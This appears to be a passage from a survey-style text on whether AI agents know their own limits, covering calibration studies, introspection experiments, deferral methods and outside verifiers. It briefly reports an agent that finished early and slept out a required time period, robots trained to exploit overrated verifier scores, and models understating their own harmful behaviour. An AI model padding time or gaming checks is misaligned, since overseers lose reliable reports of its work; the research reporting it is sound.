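Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards better forecasts.

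Another experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. Each model was offered nine coding tasks in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could see its earlier results. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It did not get better at telling the tasks apart, but it made better use of its existing ability by accepting less work. For example, if an agent accepts only the half of the offers that it rates highest, and 65% of those succeed, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per offer, even though its forecasts discriminate no better than those of an agent that accepts everything.

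All the models made roughly rational choices given the probabilities they stated. Their poor decisions came from overconfident probabilities, so better decision-making alone would not have corrected them. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, despite instructions to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

Agents also misjudge how long tasks will take them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models released in 2026 to forecast their running times on 222 tasks, including science questions, software engineering and research. The researchers then compared the forecasts with separate runs that had no time limit.

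| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

These agents overestimated how long their own work would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. But the agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times.

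The earlier experiments with rebuilt programs show how an average can mislead. Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both models guessed around an hour and a half for most programs, whatever the program was, and Opus 4.8's average was closer because it happened to work for about that long.

### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether AI agents forecast their own success better as they gather evidence during a task. They gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every tool call, such as running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, which at first made them better at telling successes from failures. But it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed,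 and the early improvement disappeared. Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at telling successes from failures. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models they tested became less confident as the work progressed. They showed copies of each model a partial record of the work. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. The copies were told to look for signs of confusion, and they judged a record instead of pausing in the middle of their own work, which may explain the difference from the Sonnet models. The tasks and models also differed.

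This falling confidence was of little use as a warning because it fell by almost the same amount in successful and failed attempts. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded. Between the first quarter and the halfway point, Gemini 3 Pro became better at separating successes from failures, but Opus 4.5 became worse.

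Training can improve a model's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for giving accurate probabilities of success at each step of household tasks, text games and simulated shopping. The reward was a form of the Brier score that compared each probability with whether the whole attempt succeeded. On recorded attempts, the AUC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

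A much simpler predictor used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output. Its AUC was between 0.79 and 0.86, and it beat the trained model in two of the three settings. The trained model had still learned something more, because its forecasts remained informative after Hathidara controlled for steps and length. In further training on live household tasks, the calibration error fell from 42% to below 12%. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent would need to do to decide whether to start again.

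### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model's forecast of its own performance could be accurate because the model has private knowledge of itself, or because anyone could see that the task was easy. To separate these explanations, researchers compare the model's forecast with an outside observer's.

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models from five families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), predicted whether their own answers and those of other models were right. The models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers, whether or not they were first trained for the task.

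A model might have private knowledge of its own ability that does not reach its answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) looked for such knowledge with probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes of a model's own activity could predict whether its answers were right. On mathematical problems, probes of other models predicted this just as well, and on factual questions the model's own probes had at most a small advantage. These results are for full test sets, in which many questions are easy or hard for every model. Private knowledge would show up more clearly on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

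The same issue arises when models predict their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when someone objects. They tested twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and calculated how well various predictions correlated with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

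| Information available | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, from another model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, from other models' predictions about themselves |

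The observer with the same record was always Claude Sonnet 4, which might have been better at reading records than some of the smaller models. But the models were also no better at predicting their own behaviour from their own record than at predicting another model's behaviour from that model's record, so the useful information was in the record, which any observer could read.

Models mostly find the same subjects difficult, so in some tests a model's self-assessment could add little to what other models' results already showed. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's accuracy across subjects is specific to that model. The other models' average accuracy in each subject correlated at 0.83 with the target model's accuracy, while the target's own predictions reached only 0.43, even after it had seen the questions. The results of similar models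 are therefore a better guide than a new model's own predictions when deciding which subjects to trust it with.

Asking models about themselves also biased their estimates, which for harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than when the question was about AI agents in general. The largest models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

The number of events in an agent's transcript can predict how long the agent ran about as well as the agent's own estimate afterwards. In a preliminary comparison by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time for agents in the Claude Code software, while the agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.86. For agents in OpenAI's Codex software, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48.

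### Reports on internal states

It is hard to tell from conversation whether a model can observe its own internal states, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

He obtained a pattern representing dust by recording a model's activity in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the thought and identified it before mentioning the word. This excludes cases in which the model infers the thought from noticing that it keeps writing about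 dust.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so by the rule of three its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. These results are good evidence that some of its reports depended on its internal state.

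The ability is narrow, however, and the model missed most of the injections. In one trial where the injected concept was the ocean, the model reported detecting nothing and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. He could confirm that the model had detected and named a concept, but he could not confirm its descriptions of how the experience felt, which it may have made up.

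Another experiment shows that a model's report about its intentions can depend on an internal state and still be false, because the state itself may be faulty. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that point, the model described the word as its own choice.

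None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect that it lacks the skill for a task. Noticing an added concept is much simpler, because there is something definite to notice.

Some apparently introspective reports come from the written record. Language models have no internal clock, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents could estimate quite accurately how long a finished run had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. The transcripts contained file dates, timestamps and the durations of earlier commands. After the researchers removed these cues and the model's encrypted reasoning, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Astra and Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1.

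An agent can keep time reliably by reading a clock, without any introspection. When asked to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the work early and then slept until the time was up.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A correction for overconfidence depends on the tasks used to fit it. Platt calibration worked well for GPT-5.2-Codex on tasks that it solved 35% of the time, and the corrected forecasts average about 35%. If the next tasks were harder and it solved only 10% of them, but its raw forecasts stayed as high, the corrected forecasts would be about 25 points too high. This would not happen if the raw forecasts fell enough on the harder tasks, but an AUC of 0.58 gives little reason to expect that.

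Training a model on its own record has a similar limitation. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, and the models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in their training data but did not improve broadly on other tests. For example, training a model to state how often it does something did not help it predict its behaviour when it saw the exact questions. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. One could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but that might change the behaviour again. The truck whose forecast affected its driving had the same difficulty, except that here learning to forecast causes the change.

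### A robot that revised its own checks

A written description can supply some of what an agent can't find by introspection. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard text file that records a robot's body, sensors, controls and software functions. The file must mark a value as unknown if the evidence does not settle it. It also distinguishes between a controller accepting a command and the command having its intended physical effect. For the robot in the paper's experiment, a success message from the gripper shows only that the gripper moved as commanded. The file lists whether the gripper is holding anything as unknown, because the robot has no sensor that could establish this.

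An experiment tested the description file with an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol to write control programs for a simulated one-armed robot. The agent had to write a program that would pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. In the final test, the program had to do this unattended after the simulator was reset. The agent had 110 minutes and at most four attempts at the final test. It had the description file in some runs and not in others.

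| | With the file | Without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | after 50.4 minutes | none within 110 minutes |
| Successful grasps | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Calls to the language model | 103 | 186 |
| Reported step failures | 22 | 48 |

Before acting, the agent checked whether the objects it had seen, the robot's description and the available controls supported the request. When a step failed and exposed an unsupported assumption, the agent revised the program and its checks. It kept the revised checks and reused them when the task changed to moving a cube to the other side of a table. It completed this task in 94.5 minutes, after 34 reported step failures.

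In assumption-alignment tracking, by contrast, designers write the checks in advance. An agent that writes its own checks can add one for a fault its designers never considered, but the fault may have to occur first. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a reset undoes the damage.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of self-assessment. The file gave the agent facts about the robot's arm and gripper that the other agent had to find by trial and error, and those facts might explain the difference even without any checks. Luck could also account for much of it, because Guarino and colleagues report only one run in each condition. All four successful grasps were among the ten attempts made with the file, out of 29 in total. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, but they were not independent, because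 each agent kept adapting the same program.

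## What should an agent do about what it cannot check?

An agent that can't tell whether its model, data or objective fits a task still has to decide whether to attempt it. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 100 and a failed one −400, while handing the run to a competent human driver is worth 80. If the truck's chance of success is p, acting alone is worth

100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400,

which is more than 80 only if p is above 0.96. A truck that puts its chance at 0.98 expects 90, so it sets off. If the true chance is 0.90, it gets 50 on average instead of 80.

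The opposite mistake loses less. If the truck puts its chance of success at 0.90 when the truth is 0.98, it hands over a run that was worth 90 and loses only 10. Handing over can never lose it more than 20, since even a certain success is worth only 100. The truck therefore has good reason to hand over when it doubts its own estimate. If it thought 0.98 and 0.90 equally likely to be right, it would average them to 0.94 and hand over to the driver, but an overconfident truck doesn't doubt its estimate enough to do this.

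A fairly long record without failures could justify acting alone. By the rule of three, the truck must complete about 75 runs without a failure before the upper bound on its failure rate drops to 4%, and those runs have to resemble the next one.

### Safety margins

Israelsen and colleagues want designers of agents to adopt two engineering principles: use well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty for the important assumptions, and leave enough margin that errors in those assumptions matter little. Engineers who are unsure of a load leave such a margin by building the part stronger than their calculations require. The part's factor of safety is the ratio of the load it can bear to the load they expect.

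The truck could subtract a fixed margin from its estimated chance of success and act alone only if the result is above 0.96. But the estimate can't exceed 1, so a margin of 0.04 or more would make the truck hand over every run. It works better to multiply the estimated failure rate by a factor of safety. In the example, the truck estimated a 2% failure rate, but the actual rate was 10%, five times as high. With a factor of safety of five, it would act alone only if its estimated failure rate was below 0.8%, so it would have handed this run over.

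A margin can protect an agent that does not know which of its assumptions is false. If the truck leaves an hour early, it can still arrive on time despite roadworks, a slow processor, a closed bridge or delays that nobody thought of, as long as the total delay is less than an hour. The extra hour does not protect against a capture.

The size of the margin usually comes from a record of past errors, which vary widely between systems. In the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex failed about twice as often as its advance forecasts implied, while Gemini 3 Pro failed roughly 80 times as often, so a margin fitted to one would have been useless for the other.

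### Preparing for the worst model

An agent can also keep several models and judge each action by its expected result under the worst of them. Suppose one of the truck's models puts its chance of success at 0.99 and another puts it at 0.97. Acting alone is worth 95 under the first and 85 under the second. The worse figure is still above 80, so the truck sets off. But its true chance is 0.90, and the method guards only against the models the agent has included.

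Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a decision-maker who regards every model on the list as an approximation. Such a person also considers probability distributions that no theory supports, but takes them less seriously the further they are from the listed models. In the easiest version to compute, which Hansen and Sargent proposed earlier, the score of an action is

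V = min<sub>p</sub> { E<sub>p</sub>[u] + λ × min<sub>q∈Q</sub> R(p‖q) }.

Here Q is the list of models, E<sub>p</sub>[u] is the action's expected value under distribution p, and R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance in Berk's result about misspecified learning. The more the agent fears that all the models are wrong, the smaller λ is.

With λ = 500, the distribution that gives the truck its lowest score has a failure rate of about 7.8%, compared with 3% under the more pessimistic model. Acting alone would be worth about 61 under that distribution, and the penalty for departing from the model adds about 14, for a score of 75. Handing over is worth 80 whatever the distribution, so the truck hands over. With λ = 1000, acting alone scores about 81, so the truck sets off. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the ordinary worst-case rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues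 call someone who uses the ordinary rule neutral towards misspecification, because that person worries about which model is right but not about whether all the models are wrong.

They also separate what the decision-maker is sure of from what it does. One action is clearly better only if it scores at least as high starting from each model on the list. With λ = 500, acting alone scores about 91 starting from the first model and 75 starting from the second, so neither option is clearly better, and the cautious rule decides. A truck could report this to its dispatcher, who would then know that the truck chose out of caution and not because one option was clearly better.

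The theory takes the list of models as given, and someone has to choose λ, which may affect the decision. A very small λ is not a safe default. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn that allowing for too many ways a model could be wrong may leave little useful to say about the decision.

The divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to an event the model rules out, so if every model on the list rules out an ambush, no positive λ will make the truck prepare for one. The truck still gets some protection if its models allow for captures, because raising the probability of capture covers every cause, including an ambush, much as the extra hour covers every cause of delay, though it doesn't help the truck choose which streets to avoid.

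### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine worst-case planning with a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities it assigns to a list of possible worlds. At each step, it selects worlds in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across those worlds.

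Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose instead. It samples one possible world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

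Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the truck driving onto a frozen lake. For any such event that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w<sub>E</sub>.

Here w<sub>E</sub> is the agent's starting probability for a rival world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. If w<sub>E</sub> is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the risk to 1%, but a β of 0.999 limits it only to 100%, which is no protection.

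The proof uses much the same device as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, in which an untested threat of punishment kept the agent following a bad policy. Here the threat keeps the truck off the ice until the mentor has driven there, so the designers don't have to list ice as a danger. The drawback is that the agent also avoids beneficial new actions until the mentor has tried them, so a sufficiently pessimistic truck won't be the first to take a safe new shortcut.

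The guarantee also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the real world and the mentor's policy, and this assumption fails when the agent's model is misspecified. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption plausible by including every computable world, but then the agent is far too slow to run. They give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, and they point out that no general limit on an agent's losses is possible in worlds with traps.

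On the other hand, the agent requires relatively little of the mentor. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan, whereas a supervisor who watches for trouble has to recognise one before it goes wrong.

### Learning how much autonomy to take

An agent can hand over control to a person by degrees. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that choose a level of autonomy along with each action. At the lowest level, a person does the job. At the next, the robot asks for approval before acting. Above that, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest level it acts alone. The robot learns from past approvals, refusals and overrides to predict future ones, and plans to minimise a total penalty that includes a penalty for using the person's time.

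Suppose it costs 20 for a dispatcher to drive the truck through a junction and 4 for her to consider a request. If she refuses, she has to drive. Ignoring the truck's own driving costs, asking costs 4 + 20(1 − a) on average, where a is her chance of approving. Asking therefore costs less than handing over immediately if a is above 0.2. A truck that has learned that she nearly always refuses at this junction should stop asking. If she nearly always approves, the truck should seek more autonomy, but Basich and colleagues require it to get her permission before it tries a level it has not been allowed to use.

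They tested this in simulation with a delivery robot that had to go through doors and cross roads on a campus. The table shows how the robot divided its actions when it repeated the same delivery.

| Level of autonomy | At the start | After 25 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
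| Robot acts under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After 150 attempts and about 275 responses from the person, the robot chose the best level in nearly all the situations it could still reach. With a new random delivery each time, it needed about 450 attempts and 375 responses to do as well across the whole campus. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses.

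These percentages measure something narrower than competence in the usual sense, because Basich and colleagues define the best level as the one that would lose the least if the robot knew exactly how the person would respond. If a dispatcher believes that the truck succeeds 98% of the time when the truth is 90%, she will let it drive alone, and the truck will learn to do so. It will then be at its "best" level while losing 30 per run compared with handing over. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. As in the off-switch game, the benefit of deferring depends on the other party's judgment.

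The robot can also misinterpret correct feedback. If it can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and its model doesn't distinguish the two, a person who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to answer at random. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) treats this apparent randomness as a sign that the model is missing something. When a robot has seen a situation at least 30 times and still can't predict the response, it searches the sensor data its model has ignored for the feature that correlates best with the responses. It adds this feature to the model if the new predictions are clearly better on data held back for testing.

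In a similar campus simulation, the robot at first knew only how busy each crossing was and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility, the size of each door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. The experimenters included decoys, such as door colours that matched door sizes in one building. With random deliveries, the robot added only the features that influenced the person and came close to the best level of autonomy everywhere. With a single repeated delivery, it never learned that visibility mattered, because it used only one crossing, where visibility never changed. It still did much better than a robot with a fixed model. The fixed-model robot chose the best level in less than 40% of the situations it visited, more than 40 percentage points below the robot that could add features.

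The campus robot's method goes further than that of Bobu's robot arm, which could detect that a person's push didn't fit its objectives but couldn't identify what was missing. However, the campus robot could find the missing feature only because its sensors already recorded it. The method also assumes that the person is consistent and knows what the robot can do.

### Is caution any better than the model behind it?

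These methods also depend on assumptions that the agent can't fully check. The truck needs a record to set its margin, a list of models and a λ for its worst-case rule, and a good dispatcher to learn from. But the new assumptions are often weaker than the one they replace. For example, the truck's estimated failure rate can be within a factor of five of the true rate without being exactly right. Designers can also test some of the assumptions in advance, such as by comparing the dispatcher's approvals with what happened on the runs.

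Caution also has drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that always defers avoids errors of its own, but it is no use to its owner.

How much an agent gains by deferring selectively depends on how well it can tell which tasks to hand over. Suppose half of the truck's runs are easy, with a success rate of 99.5%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 90%. Acting alone is worth 97.5 on an easy run and 50 on a hard one. The truck would average about 74 if it always acted alone and 80 if it always handed over. If it handed over all the hard runs and no easy ones, it would average about 89. If it classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it averages 84. At 60%, it averages about 79, slightly worse than handing over every run. Selective deferral beats handing over every run only if the truck classifies more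 than about 63% of each kind correctly.

The value of handing over also changes with circumstances, so a fixed level of caution will be wrong in some cases. If one driver covers twenty trucks and each hand-over is worth only 40, the truck should act alone whenever its chance of success is above 0.88. During a chase there may be nobody to hand over to, so reassessing after a surprise may show too late that the truck should have stayed in the garage.

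### Judgment from outside

Someone other than the agent can also judge whether a run should go ahead. Suppose 10% of the truck's planned runs would fail. An inspector stops 80% of those, along with 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and a human driver takes over every run she stops. The average value is

0.855 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 + 0.125 × 80 = 87.5.

This is better than 50 for the truck alone and 80 for the driver alone, as long as each inspection costs less than 7.5. But if the inspector relies on a copy of the truck's model and stops only 20% of the runs that would fail, the average is 58.7, and it would be better to let the driver do everything. The inspector's ability to notice failures that the truck misses matters most.

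Independence of this kind tends to be expensive. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 verifiers, which are methods for scoring a robot's behaviour, and sort them by who or what supplies the judgment:

- People compare runs, score them or take over the controls. Their judgments are closest to what the task is really for, but they are slow and costly.
- Written rules and formal proofs are cheap to apply once someone has written them. They can give very strong guarantees, provided that the rule and the physical assumptions match the task.
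- Trained models can score every moment of a run cheaply, but may fail on data unlike their training data.
- Signals from the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty about what to do next, cost almost nothing. They measure whether behaviour looks familiar to the robot, so a familiar-looking failure can get a high score.

Wan and colleagues find that judgments take fewer resources and come earlier and more often as their source moves closer to the model being judged, but they also become harder to trust. This finding comes from their reading of the literature, and they did not test all the verifiers on the same tasks. The pattern also partly reflects missing evidence, since researchers have least often established the reliability of the two groups of verifiers that need the fewest resources.

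Some methods use a small amount of judgment that is hard to obtain to improve a signal that is easy to obtain. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over a self-driving car whenever it gets into an unsafe state. The method uses these moments to set a threshold on the car's uncertainty, so that the car can later flag similar states itself. This still relies on the car's uncertainty being high when it is in danger.

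An outsider can give the agent information that more computation won't. The bakery can see that the doughnuts are crushed even if the truck's rewards don't account for the damage. A dispatcher may have heard about a flood, and a manufacturer can compare hundreds of trucks. An outsider can also set the competency standard and refuse to lower it when the truck performs poorly.

But outsiders have limited knowledge too. Developers usually test an automatic verifier by how often it agrees with people, but Wan and colleagues found that studies report this agreement much more often than the people's own error rate. Written rules can also be inadequate, since a robot can meet a rule's definition of the final state exactly and still fail at the task. According to the survey, benchmarks that check safety separately from success consistently show that robots that complete more tasks are not safer.

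Distribution shift affects verifiers as well, so a verifier with an excellent record in one setting may be much less reliable in another. For example, one verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and model-generated video of the same tasks.

A verifier can also become less reliable when developers use its scores for training. Developers can measure a verifier's errors on behaviour with known outcomes. If 95% of the errors are below 0.1, they can attach a margin of 0.1 to later scores, but this margin holds only while later behaviour comes from the same source. Training a robot to get high scores favours any behaviour that the verifier overrates, so the old margin no longer applies. Some methods keep updating the margin, but their guarantee holds only in the long run.

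Wan and colleagues suggest checking for this with a panel of verifiers that the robot never trained against. If training raises the robot's score by 30 points on the original verifier but by only 6 on the panel, only a fifth of the apparent improvement appears on the panel. Researchers have measured how such gaps grow in language models, but robotics does not yet have a shared benchmark for them. The panel could also be wrong in the same way as the original verifier, particularly if developers built them all from the same pretrained model.
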